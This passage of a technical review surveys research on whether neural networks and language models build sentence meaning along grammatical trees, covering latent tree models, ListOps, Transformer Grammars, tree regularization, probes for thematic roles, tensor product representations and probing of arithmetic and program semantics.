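Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, repeated the comparison on ten tasks, averaging five runs for each. They tested three trivial kinds of tree alongside the parser's and ST-Gumbel's. A balanced tree repeatedly halves the sentence, a left-branching tree adds words one by one from the left, and a right-branching tree adds them from the right. The scores below are for four of the tasks, again with a network that first adds context to the words. The first two are accuracies, and the others are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a correct text.

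| Tree | Relation between two nouns | Inference | Translation into Chinese | Reproducing the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 68.6 | 82.8 | 22.2 | 72.9 |
| ST-Gumbel | 69.2 | 82.9 | 22.3 | 75.3 |
| Balanced | 69.6 | 82.6 | 22.3 | 76.0 |
| Left-branching | 67.7 | 82.8 | 21.6 | 72.9 |
| Right-branching | 68.7 | 82.8 | 23.1 | 80.4 |

The trivial trees matched or beat the parser's on nearly every task. Shi and colleagues suggest that balanced trees do well because they are shallow. In a balanced tree of 32 words, each word passes through five merges to reach the top, while in a left-branching tree the first word passes through 31. Some of a word's information may get lost at each merge. To test this explanation, they generated random trees that varied in how balanced they were. Performance on three tasks generally improved as the trees became shallower.

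Depth can't explain the success of right-branching trees, which are as deep as left-branching ones. Shi and colleagues point out that right-branching trees keep the first words closest to the top. This helps when the network has to write a sentence from left to right, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Both explanations are about how easily words reach the final vector, not what they mean. Shi and colleagues suggest that networks may learn enough syntax from the task without an explicit tree, but they don't claim that parse trees are useless.

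### A task that needs the right tree

In *ListOps* (2018), Nangia and Bowman created a task that is easy with the correct tree and hard without it. The network has to calculate the value of nested lists such as

[MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ]

The smaller of 4 and 7 is 4, and the largest of 2, 9, 4 and 0 is 9, so the answer is 9. With the correct tree, a network only has to store one operation and its result so far. If it groups "9 [MIN 4" together instead, it has to store both a 9 that belongs to an outer operation and an unfinished minimum. The amount it has to store grows as the lists become more deeply nested.

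A TreeLSTM with the correct trees got 98.7% of the answers right. The best LSTM managed 74.4%, although its vectors were eight times as long. RL-SPINN reached only 64.8% and ST-Gumbel 61.0%. Different runs of each model agreed on their trees about as often as random trees do, and one run of RL-SPINN found 71% of the correct phrases while another found 18.5%. Training on 990,000 examples instead of 90,000 didn't solve the problem.

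### Why did the models miss the grammar?

These networks were all small, and researchers trained each for a single task, so they are now mainly of historical interest. But they still help distinguish three explanations that are easy to confuse.

Perhaps the tasks didn't require the network to build meanings phrase by phrase. The topic of a news item can often be guessed from a few words, and in Shi and colleagues' experiments all the trees scored about 92% on that task. The success of random trees on inference also fits this explanation. But ListOps does require the right grouping, and the latent tree models failed there too.

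Their failure on ListOps seems to have come from how they were trained. *Cooperative Learning of Disjoint Syntax and Semantics* (2019) reports almost perfect accuracy for a latent tree model trained with proximal policy optimization, a method that limits how much the parser can change in each update. Without this method, the model did no better than RL-SPINN. *Ordered Memory* (2019) used a different design and reached 99.9% accuracy, recovering the correct trees perfectly. A network can therefore discover the right tree from answers alone, at least when there is one clearly best way to group the input.

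The networks that used the conventional parser's trees didn't have to learn to parse, so poor parser training can't explain why those trees helped so little. It remains possible that useful composition doesn't follow grammatical trees. The trivial trees support this for networks that compress a sentence into one vector, but any deep tree is at a disadvantage in such networks, and a different design or task might favour grammatical trees. For example, *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) describes a network that learns to compress and reconstruct sentences and discovers grammatical phrases without seeing annotated trees.

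### Building grammatical trees into a Transformer

Language models provide another test, because predicting the next word often depends on grammar. Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Grammars*, trained Transformers to produce words together with the brackets of their parse trees:

(S (NP the actor NP) (VP thanked (NP the chef NP) VP) S)

NP marks a noun phrase, VP a verb phrase and S a sentence. When a phrase closes, the model computes one vector for it from the vectors of its parts. From then on, it can no longer look at those parts directly. After "the actor" closes, for example, anything the model needs to know about those two words has to come from the phrase's vector. The vector for "thanked the chef" likewise combines "thanked" with the finished vector for "the chef". (It can also pick up information about the actor, because the model can look at the finished subject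 while it processes "thanked", so composition isn't strictly bottom-up.)

Sartran and colleagues compared this model with one that had the same brackets but could look at all earlier words, and with one that had only the words. They trained 100 copies of each, with 252 million parameters per copy, on about 40 million words of news. The grammar score is the average over 31 test suites, which test whether the model's probabilities for chosen sentences are in the order grammar predicts. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 30 is like choosing among 30 equally likely words.

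| Model | Grammar score | Perplexity, single sentences | Perplexity, whole documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 69.5 | 31.2 | 23.1 |
| Words and brackets | 80.2 | 29.8 | 22.1 |
| Transformer Grammar | 82.5 | 30.3 | 26.3 |

The Transformer Grammar also beat Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, which scored 79.7. But most of the gain over the words-only model came from the brackets. Composing phrases into single vectors added just 2.3 points to the grammar score and made the model worse at predicting text, especially in long documents. It did particularly badly on rare words and on words repeated from earlier sentences, which are easier to predict when the model has access to the exact wording.

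The two models with brackets also had help during the test from a separate parser, which supplied likely parses for each sentence. Chinchilla and the words-only model had no such help.

When Sartran and colleagues trained Transformer Grammars on incorrect trees (left-branching, right-branching or reversed), the grammar score fell to between 52 and 57, well below the words-only model's. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) likewise found that trivial trees made a model with brackets worse at grammar and at predicting text. So the success of trivial trees on Shi and colleagues' tasks doesn't carry over to language modelling.

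These comparisons were also meant to check whether brackets help just because the model performs more computation on a longer sequence. They aren't ideal for this, since any harm from misleading brackets may cancel out the benefit of the extra computation. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) used a better control, adding meaningless "pause" tokens after each word. Models with a billion parameters did better with either brackets or pauses than with words alone, so some of the benefit of brackets may come from extra computation.

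### Rewarding a model for tree-like hidden states

Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025), in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, left the Transformer's design unchanged and added a second training goal. Their method, TreeReg, is based on the idea behind tree projections, that a phrase's representation should depend little on its surroundings. It uses the outputs of a few attention heads at one layer. Let hⱼ be the vector at word j, scaled to length 1. The independence of the phrase from word i to word j is

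SCIN(i, j) = ‖orth(hⱼ, hᵢ₋₁)‖ + ‖orth(hⱼ₊₁, hⱼ)‖

where orth(x, y) is what remains of x after removing the part that points along y. Its length is 1 if the two vectors are at right angles and 0 if they are parallel. The score is therefore highest when the vector at the end of the phrase is at right angles to the vectors just before and just after the phrase.

For each phrase in the parse tree, TreeReg then compares the correct way of splitting it with all the others. A split's score s is the sum of the SCIN values of its two parts, and the loss is

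loss = log Σ exp(s of each possible split) − s of the correct split

Suppose the correct split of "thanked the chef", [thanked] [the chef], scores 3 and the alternative, [thanked the] [chef], scores 2. The loss is log(e³ + e²) − 3, or about 0.31. If training lowers the alternative's score to 1, the loss falls to about 0.13.

Nandi and colleagues tried this on small models trained from scratch and on Sheared Llama, an existing model with 1.3 billion parameters. SyntaxGym contains grammar tests like those Sartran and colleagues used. All figures are percentages.

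| Model | Test | Without TreeReg | With TreeReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, trained on the task | Turning statements into questions | 42.1 | 99.6 |
| 4 layers, trained on the task | Changing past tense to present | 47.2 | 90.4 |
| 16 layers, trained on news | BLiMP | 72.2 | 74.8 |
| 16 layers, trained on news | SyntaxGym | 71.9 | 80.0 |
| Sheared Llama, trained further on news | BLiMP | 80.7 | 81.9 |
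| Sheared Llama, trained further on news | SyntaxGym | 83.9 | 85.5 |
| Sheared Llama, trained further on inference | MultiNLI | 65.9 | 68.1 |
| Sheared Llama, trained further on inference | MoNLI | 1.9 | 43.5 |

The 16-layer model beat the ordinary model's final SyntaxGym score with half the training data. Its perplexity fell from 49.1 to 44.6 on a different collection of news, but rose slightly on text like its training data. In another experiment, the language-model training used Wikipedia, and the parsed news was used only for TreeReg. Perplexity on the other news collection then rose from 332 to 411.

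To test whether the trees had to be correct, Nandi and colleagues also trained the 16-layer model with random ones. The gain on SyntaxGym disappeared, but the BLiMP score still rose to 73.4, so almost half of the gain on BLiMP didn't depend on correct trees.

MoNLI, the most relevant test for meaning, checks whether a model understands how negation changes what follows from a sentence. For example, "The actor has no pets" implies "The actor has no dogs", although having pets doesn't imply having dogs. Ordinary training on inference made Sheared Llama get almost every item wrong, which suggests it had learned a shortcut. TreeReg prevented most of this drop, but the model still scored below the 50.3% it had achieved before the training. The researchers didn't repeat this test with random trees, so the improvement may not depend on the correct parse.

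### What imposed trees can tell us about ordinary models

A model that improves when researchers impose a tree may not have been following that tree before. The large gains in small models suggest that they were missing something the tree provided. Sheared Llama gained much less on SyntaxGym, 1.6 points instead of 8.1. Perhaps it had already learned to use similar structure in its original training. Nandi and colleagues suggest instead that its existing behavior was harder to change, and it also had less room to improve. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

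Even models trained with trees may use them for only part of their computation. In the 16-layer model, Nandi and colleagues applied TreeReg to two of the eight attention heads at layer 12. They also recovered trees from the same heads at other layers. The trees were almost random at layer 1, improved steadily up to layer 12, and were almost random again by layer 16. They conclude that the model builds a grammatical representation and then predicts the next word from it in some non-syntactic way.

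The Transformer Grammar has a separate vector for "thanked the chef", which an ordinary Transformer lacks. But the restrictions on attention determine only which words can contribute to that vector, not what the model does with them. The vector could represent the property of having thanked the chef, or it could just store "thanked" and "chef" side by side for later use, and the model could get better grammar scores either way.

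## Do the representations track who did what to whom?

Linguists call the parts that participants play in an event thematic roles. The agent does something, and the patient is the person or thing on the receiving end. In the three test sentences, the agent isn't always the subject:

| Sentence | Subject | Agent | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The actor thanked the chef. | actor | actor | chef |
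| 2. The chef thanked the actor. | chef | chef | actor |
| 3. The chef was thanked by the actor. | chef | actor | chef |

The links in an unlabelled tree don't show these roles. If a network's hidden states mainly reflect what sentences mean, we would expect sentence 1 to be closer to sentence 3, where the roles are the same, than to sentence 2, where they are reversed.

### Comparing whole sentences

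In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in BERT, the smallest GPT-2, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Persimmon with 8 billion. They left out models further trained on human feedback because they wanted to know whether predicting words is enough to learn thematic roles.

Their first experiment used 94 active sentences like "The lawyer saved the author", in which either person could plausibly have saved the other. They compared each sentence with four variants:

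| Variant | Roles | Structure | Main words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer. | same | same | near-synonyms |
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | same | different | same |
| The author saved the lawyer. | reversed | same | same |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer. | reversed | different | near-synonyms |

They represented each sentence by a single hidden state, taken from the start token for BERT and, for the other models, from the full stop. After rescaling the states so that a few extreme numbers couldn't dominate, they measured the cosine similarity between each variant and the original.

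In all four models, "The author saved the lawyer" was closer to the original than "The author was saved by the lawyer". Denning and colleagues estimate that this holds for 95% to 100% of such sentences in BERT and for 77% to 91% in Llama 2. These results come from the last layer, but the main finding was the same in the other layers.

People showed the opposite pattern. The researchers asked 120 participants to rate the similarity of sentence pairs from 1 to 100, without telling them to focus on structure or roles. Participants rated the passive version about as similar to the original as the version with near-synonyms. They rated the version with reversed roles about as different from the original as the version that changed everything.

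Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the models' representations more than thematic roles do. But shared words could explain part of the result. "The author saved the lawyer" contains the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by", so a vector that recorded only which words occur would also put the reversed sentence closer to the original than the passive is. Shared words clearly mattered, because in every model both the reversed sentence and the passive were closer to the original than "The attorney rescued the writer", which keeps the roles and the structure but replaces the nouns and verb.

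### Is overall similarity a fair test?

As in Yu and Ettinger's test of phrases, cosine similarity could miss a small part of the vector, here one that carries the roles. Suppose each hidden state has three numbers. The first records which main words occur, the second is 3 for an active sentence and −3 for a passive one, and the third is 1 if the actor is the agent and −1 if the chef is. The test sentences then have these states:

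- Sentence 1: (5, 3, 1)
- Sentence 2: (5, 3, −1)
- Sentence 3: (5, −3, 1)

The cosine similarity is 0.94 between sentences 1 and 2, but only 0.49 between sentences 1 and 3. By this measure, the network seems to represent form but not roles. Yet the third number always identifies the agent, and later layers could use it.

Overall similarity therefore shows how much of the vector the roles take up, rather than whether the vector contains them. Denning and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with the comparison with people, which is that they examined the models' internal representations but asked people for a judgement. Someone who rates two sentences as similar may remember in detail how they differ in form but not count those differences in the rating.

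### Looking for the roles in part of the network

The second experiment looked for roles in smaller parts of the network. Denning and colleagues wrote 50 sets of 24 sentences about one person giving something to another, such as "The man gave the woman the milk". (They call the receiver the patient, though many linguists would say recipient.) Each set used 12 structures, with either person as the giver. The sentences were active or passive, used "gave the woman the milk" or "gave the milk to the woman", and were plain or emphatic, as in "It was the milk that the man gave the woman". This variety prevents simple tricks, like comparing the order of the nouns and checking for "by".

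They first repeated the similarity test. When two sentences differed in only one of these three respects, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon placed sentences with the same roles closer together. When the sentences differed in two or three respects, this pattern disappeared in Llama 2 and Persimmon and reversed in GPT-2. BERT didn't show the pattern at all. In all these cases, people rated sentences with the same roles as more similar.

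The researchers then trained a linear classifier to tell, from the difference between two sentences' hidden states, whether the sentences had the same roles or reversed ones. The classifier could give most weight to a few useful numbers in that difference and ignore the rest. They trained it on ten structures, tested it on the other two, and repeated this for all 66 possible pairs of test structures.

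Accuracy was below 60% for most layers, where guessing would give 50%. The best layer, GPT-2's fifth, averaged between 59% and 67%. Its results ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the two test structures, and about a third were no better than chance. The classifier had apparently found something that worked for certain structures rather than a general representation of who gave what to whom.

Attention heads gave a much clearer result. Denning and colleagues trained classifiers on the weights that determine how much information each head passes between the verb, the two people and the object given. They did this only for BERT, because in the other models a word can't receive information from later words.

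Several of BERT's 144 attention heads did well. The best, in the eleventh of twelve layers, reached 79% accuracy, which hardly depended on how much the structures differed. In this head, the verb and the object given both put more weight on the agent than on the patient. The patient also put more weight on the agent than the agent did on the patient. This was true for most structures, wherever the agent appeared in the sentence.

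The heads can carry information that is hard to find in the hidden states, even though they compute their weights from those states, because each weight comes from comparing the states of two words. The states of "gave" and "man" can together determine that the man is the agent, even if neither does so alone and the start token doesn't store the result in a simple form. Denning and colleagues' classifiers for hidden states used one vector per sentence, so they could have missed this information.

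The researchers didn't disable the head or change its weights, so we don't know whether BERT's predictions depend on it. They also compare the head's 79% with 70.3% for people, but these figures measure different things. The human figure is the share of participants who rated the pair with the same roles as more similar, and these participants had not been trained to look for roles.

### Binding words to roles

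Adding word vectors can't distinguish sentence 1 from sentence 2, so a network has to record which word has which role. It could use unrelated vectors for "actor as agent" and "actor as patient", but it would then need one for every combination of word and role.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a more economical method called tensor product representations. Each word is a filler, each position in the structure is a role, and both have their own vectors. The method has three operations:

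- **Binding** combines a filler f with a role r by taking their outer product, f ⊗ r. This is a grid of numbers, and the number in row i and column j is fᵢ × rⱼ.
- **Summing** adds the grids for all the filler-role pairs to represent the whole structure.
- **Unbinding** recovers the filler of a role by multiplying the sum by an unbinding vector u. The product r · u is 1 for the role we want and 0 for the others.

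As an example, let "actor" be (1, 2) and "chef" be (3, 1), and let the agent role be (1, 0) and the patient role (1, 1). Writing each grid as two rows, we get for sentence 1:

- actor ⊗ agent = [1, 0] [2, 0]
- chef ⊗ patient = [3, 3] [1, 1]
- sum = [4, 3] [3, 1]

To find the agent, we need a vector whose dot product is 1 with the agent's role vector, (1, 0), and 0 with the patient's, (1, 1). That vector is (1, −1). Its dot products with the rows of the sum are 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which gives (1, 2), the vector for "actor". The unbinding vector for the patient is (0, 1), which gives (3, 1), the vector for "chef".

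For sentence 2, the sum is [4, 1] [3, 2], and the same two unbinding vectors give "chef" as the agent and "actor" as the patient. (I have left out the verb to keep the example in two dimensions. Exact unbinding with a third role would require role vectors with at least three numbers.)

The example also suggests why Denning and colleagues' classifier had a difficult task. Subtracting the sum for sentence 2 from the sum for sentence 1 gives [0, 2] [0, −1], which depends on the vectors for "actor" and "chef". The classifier therefore had to learn what a reversal looks like for many pairs of nouns, while unbinding uses the same vector for the agent whatever the noun. This difficulty can't fully explain the low accuracy, because the test sentences used the same nouns as the training sentences.

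A set of filler-role pairs is simpler than a tree. For sentence 1, the set might be {actor: agent, thanked: verb, chef: patient}. It has no entry for the phrase "thanked the chef", and adding the pairs in any order gives the same sum. We can also encode a tree this way by using positions in the tree as roles, such as "adjective of the subject", but this still records only where each word belongs, not the meaning of each phrase. A network could store such a representation, and even depend on it, without following the semantic derivation.

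### Fitting the equation to real networks

Researchers can test whether a network's vectors have this form by building vectors that certainly do and checking how well they match. McCoy, Linzen, Dunbar and Smolensky introduced the method in 2019 and applied it to recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. They choose the fillers and roles, and training then adjusts the numbers in this equation:

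h ≈ W · vec(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here h is the network's own vector, vec writes the grid as a single list, W is a matrix that converts this list to the length of h, and b is a constant vector. Soulos and colleagues extended the method in 2020 so that it could find the roles by itself. They also used the equation to edit a network's vectors by subtracting one filler-role pair and adding another.

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) applied the equation to sentences of the form "The actor will see the chef", using the roles subject, verb and object. Filling these roles with every combination of 77 occupations and five verbs gave 29,645 sentences. They tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, and three language models. For the language models, they used the last layer's hidden state at the full stop.

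| Model | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | embedding | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | embedding | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | embedding | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | language | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | language | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | language | 0.64 |

R² is the share of the variation between sentences' vectors that the equation explains, measured on sentences not used in training. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models score lower because they were not trained to represent the sentence in their state at the full stop.

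A good fit alone doesn't show that the network combines words and roles systematically, because with enough dimensions the equation can also fit a network that has unrelated vectors for "actor as subject" and "actor as object". Zhang and McCoy therefore retrained the equation for the embedding models, leaving out all sentences that had certain nouns as subjects or certain others as objects. The average R² was 0.95 on sentences with these unseen combinations and 0.97 on sentences with familiar ones. The equation could predict the vector for a noun in a new role from sentences with that noun in its other role, which would hardly be possible if the combinations were unrelated.

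Zhang and McCoy also derived other researchers' tools from the equation. For example, a linear probe for the subject should amount to unbinding. They reversed W to recover the grid, multiplied it by the unbinding vector for the subject, and compared the result with the vectors for the 77 nouns. The derived probe identified the subject in 99.7% of sentences for Qwen3-8B and 89.6% for ModernBERT. A probe trained in the usual way reached 99.9% and 99.3%, respectively.

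The equation also predicts what happens in activation patching, the method Kumon and Yanaka used for fillers and gaps. Zhang and McCoy gave the language models prompts like this:

The linguist will see the student. The student will be seen by the ___

A model should answer "linguist". Ordinary patching means replacing a hidden state from this prompt with the corresponding state from one that begins "The actor will see the student", and checking whether the answer moves towards "actor". They instead calculated the replacement from the equation, by changing which noun is bound to the subject role. Across layers and words, the effects of the calculated and ordinary replacements correlated at more than 0.999 in all three models. The equation therefore very accurately describes the differences between hidden states that the models' answers depend on.

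### Is the role "subject" or "agent"?

In every sentence that Zhang and McCoy fitted the equation to, the first noun is also the subject and the agent, like "actor" in "The actor will see the chef". Renaming the roles "agent" and "patient" wouldn't change any of their numbers, so the results can't show whether the models store grammatical roles or thematic ones.

The patching prompt does end with a passive. To complete it by interpreting the sentences, a model would have to connect the subject of "see" with the noun after "by". But it could also get the answer right by naming whichever person the second sentence hasn't mentioned yet.

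A better test would fit the equation to sentences in which the three descriptions come apart:

| Sentence | First noun | Subject of "thank" | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor thanked the chef. | actor | actor | actor |
| The chef was thanked by the actor. | chef | chef | actor |
| It was the chef that the actor thanked. | chef | actor | actor |

Researchers could fit one version of the equation with each set of roles, adding a separate filler for the type of sentence, and compare how well the versions predict sentences with new combinations of nouns. If the version with agents and patients did best, the network would be representing something closer to meaning than to grammatical form. If the network stores both kinds of role, a version that combined them should do better than either alone.

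An intervention could then test whether the network uses thematic roles. Researchers would learn vectors for "actor as agent" and "waiter as agent" from active sentences only. In the hidden states for "The chef was thanked by the actor", they would replace the actor vector with the waiter vector by subtracting one and adding the other, then ask the model who did the thanking. If the vectors encode thematic roles, the answer should change to "the waiter". If they encode subjects instead, the edit should fail, because the actor isn't the subject of this sentence.

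McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing experiment in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They studied the hidden state at the full stop in seven language models, using sentences with varied structures, some of them passive. In one version of the equation, each word's role was its position counted from both ends of the sentence. In another, it was the chain of labelled links from the word to the root of the dependency tree. In a third, every word had the same role.

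To compare these versions, McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to write out the original sentence from the model's hidden state, then gave it the vectors built from the equation. The decoder did much better with vectors based on positions than with vectors based on grammatical roles. The researchers conclude that the state at the full stop mainly records word order.

None of the three versions used thematic roles, but this measure would have put a version that did at a disadvantage. The decoder had to reproduce every word in order, and sentences 1 and 3 have the same agent and patient. Even a model that stored the roles perfectly would need other information to tell the two sentences apart. So the result is better evidence that the full stop preserves word order than that it lacks thematic roles.

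McCoy and colleagues found more evidence of grammatical structure when they gave GPT-OSS-20B tasks such as turning active sentences into passive ones or past tense into present. They replaced the hidden states for the input at every layer with vectors built from the equation. The roles that worked best described each word's place in the sentence, such as "adjective of the object". With vectors built from these roles, the model did almost as well as with its own states.

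They could also edit the structure. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the one for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. The model then usually gave the output it would give for "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, including edits to arithmetic, logic and computer code, the output was as intended 90% of the time. Edits based on sentence structure worked well, while edits based only on word order mostly failed.

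So GPT-OSS uses something like grammatical roles in these tasks, at least when it has to rearrange a sentence. Editing a word's state was almost enough to replace it with another word, but to change its role, McCoy and colleagues generally had to edit the states of later words too, so information about structure seems to be more spread out. However, all the input sentences in the grammar tasks were active, so here too the subject was always the agent. A model can make "The actor thanked the chef" passive by moving the object to the front and putting the subject after "by", without representing the actor as the one who did the thanking.

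### Separate parts for syntax and semantics

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, asked more broadly whether language models keep syntax and semantics in separate parts of their hidden states. They studied GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters. They averaged the hidden states of all the words in each sentence and trained a matrix to transform these averages into vectors with a syntactic part, a semantic part and a remainder.

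They used examples to define the two parts. Training brought a sentence and its paraphrase close together in the semantic part. In the syntactic part, it did the same for sentences with the same grammatical template but different words, such as "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting". The paraphrases came from an existing collection of 3,900 pairs, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the sentences with matching templates.

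To test the result, Saha and colleagues took 627 new sentences and checked whether each part could pick out the right match from a large set of candidates. They scored each part by its advantage over the other:

advantage = (success rate of the intended part − success rate of the other part) / success rate of the intended part

A score of 0 means that both parts do equally well, and 1 means that the other part never succeeds. They compared three kinds of matrix, from the most restricted to the least:

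| What the matrix may do | Syntactic part | Semantic part |
|---|---|---|
| Only sort the existing numbers into groups | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotate the vector | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Apply any reversible linear map, within limits | 0.94 | 0.66 |

(These figures are for Pythia 410M according to the caption, but for GPT-2 XL according to the text.) Syntax and semantics in this sense therefore overlap in the individual numbers of the hidden state, but a rotation separates them fairly well. This also fits the toy example about overall similarity, in which a small part of the vector could carry the roles regardless of the rest.

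Saha and colleagues point out that a paraphrase usually shares many words with the original. The semantic part could therefore succeed by recording only which words a sentence contains. It would then treat "The actor thanked the chef" and "The chef thanked the actor" as paraphrases. The syntactic part would also group them together, because they have the same template. Both parts could therefore perform well without either one recording who thanked whom.

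Saha and colleagues also used the two parts to predict activity in the language areas of people's brains, and the semantic part predicted it better. They tested the effect of removing a part only in small recurrent networks that did simple cognitive tasks without language, where removing one part harmed one task much more than another. They didn't do this in a language model, so the separation there shows that one can read two kinds of information from different parts of the vector, but not that the model uses them separately. Applying Denning and colleagues' comparison to the semantic part alone would show whether it contains more than a list of words. If it does, sentence 1 should be closer to sentence 3 than to sentence 2.

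## Where meaning is exactly defined, do models compute the intermediate steps?

We can't easily tell whether a network has computed the meaning of "thanked the chef", because nobody can write down the correct result. But in the arithmetic expression 9 − (5 − 2), the brackets give the tree and the part inside them equals 3, so we know what to look for in the network. The nested lists of ListOps have the same advantage. With programs, researchers can also redefine the commands, which changes what a program does but not its form.

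### Looking for a subtotal

Matsumoto, Heinzerling and colleagues (2022), in *Tracing and Manipulating Intermediate Values in Neural Math Problem Solvers*, trained a six-layer Transformer on 190,000 problems like (154 − 38) − (290 − 67). It solved new ones almost perfectly. For problems of the form a − (b − c), they found the ten directions along which each layer's hidden states vary most. They then measured how closely each direction tracks the inputs, the subtotal b − c and the answer. These are some of the correlations, ignoring their signs:

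| Value | Layer 3, first direction | Layer 3, second | Layer 3, third | Layer 5, first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| b | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| c | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| b − c | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Answer | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Layer 3 has a direction for each input, and layer 5 has one for the answer. The 0.83 for b − c follows from the arithmetic, so it isn't evidence of a subtotal. If a, b and c vary independently and equally, b − c has a correlation of about 0.82 with the answer because it is part of the answer. Similarly, it has a correlation of about 0.71 with b or c alone. None of these directions seems to stand for b − c, so the network may combine all three numbers at once. A linear probe could still find b − c in layer 3 by subtracting one direction from another, even if the network never does so.

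Matsumoto and colleagues also intervened on the network's hidden states. For 617 − (555 − 602), they moved the states along layer 3's direction for b (here 555), and the answer changed from 664 to values between about 200 and 1,000. The changes largely matched what a different b would have produced. A direction in layer 4 that also tracked b (0.81) did much worse on this test. The network therefore uses the layer 3 direction, but b is an input, so researchers would have to intervene on b − c to find out whether the network computes the subtotal.

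### Grammars without meaning

A context-free grammar is a set of rules that each replace one symbol with a sequence of others, regardless of the surrounding symbols. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented such grammars with seven levels. For example, one rule replaces 10 with 7 9 9, and a lower-level rule replaces 7 with 2 2 1. The rules produce strings of 1s, 2s and 3s, typically 200 to 350 symbols long. These strings are hard to parse because the same short stretch can belong to many different phrases.

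The standard way to parse them is dynamic programming, which works out which short stretches could be phrases and then combines neighbours into longer ones. A stretch from i to j can be an A if there is a rule A → B C and a point k between them such that

- the stretch from i to k can be a B, and
- the stretch from k to j can be a C.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 on these strings, without showing them the trees. They then used a linear probe to predict which phrase each symbol belongs to at each level. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for the hardest grammar:

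| Network | Smallest phrases | Largest phrases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | 100 | 85.9 |
| GPT-2 with attention based on relative position | 100 | 93.5 |
| GPT-2 with fixed attention | 100 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa, trained to fill in missing symbols | 100 | 77.5 |
| Random weights | 71.3 | 68.6 |

At the end of a phrase, the probe needed only the hidden states at that position and its immediate neighbours. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that, after correcting for distance, the last symbol of a phrase tends to attend to the last symbol of a neighbouring phrase. Dynamic programming needs this kind of link, because information about the first phrase is at its end and has to reach the end of the second before the network can recognise the larger phrase they form. They take this as strong evidence that the networks largely mimic dynamic programming.

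The network with fixed attention complicates this conclusion. Each of its attention heads averages over a set number of preceding symbols, so it can't attend selectively to the ends of phrases. Yet its trees were just as readable, and its predictions were closer to the true probabilities than those of the original GPT-2 design. The network with relative attention predicted even better, so flexible attention does help, but a network can reach hidden states like these without attending selectively to the ends of phrases. Allen-Zhu and Li's main evidence comes from probes and attention patterns, so it doesn't establish that the networks rely on those attention links.

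There is a theoretical reason to expect some parsing. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) considers text generated by a context-free grammar whose rules have probabilities. The best prediction for a missing word w is then

P(w | other words) = Σ_A P(A → w) · P(A at the gap | other words)

where A ranges over categories such as noun and adjective. In "The actor thanked the ___ chef", suppose the gap is an adjective with probability 0.8 and a noun with probability 0.2. If "famous" makes up 5% of adjectives and is never a noun, its probability is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. An existing parsing method, the inside-outside algorithm, computes the probabilities of the categories by considering every possible tree. A perfect predictor can therefore be a parser. But any other method that gives the same probabilities predicts equally well, so the proof can't tell us which method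 a trained network uses.

These experiments concern only syntax. The string 2 2 1 doesn't stand for anything, so a network that builds the right tree has no meanings to combine.

### Changing what a program means

Programs have both a form and an exact meaning. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) uses a simple language with five commands, which tell a robot on a grid to move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "move, turn right, move". After the first command the robot is one square further north, after the second it faces east, and after the third it is one square further east.

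They trained a Transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random programs. In the training text, each program followed five pairs of grids, each pair showing a grid before and after the program ran. The text never included the states in between. Given new pairs of grids, the model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

Jin and Rinard then trained probes on the model's hidden states as it wrote the program. The probes had to predict three things about the robot after each command: its direction, its position relative to the start and whether it faced an obstacle. But the hidden states might contain only the starting grids and a list of commands, and the probes might have learned to run the program themselves.

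To test this, they changed the meanings of the commands. In one version they swapped left and right, so "move, turn right, move" takes the robot west instead of east. In another they reassigned all five commands so that, for example, "turn right" means "move". They kept the programs and hidden states the same, worked out the robot's new path and trained new probes to predict it. If the hidden states held only a list of commands, the new probes should do as well as the old ones. The scores below are percentages that combine accuracy on the three questions.

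| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

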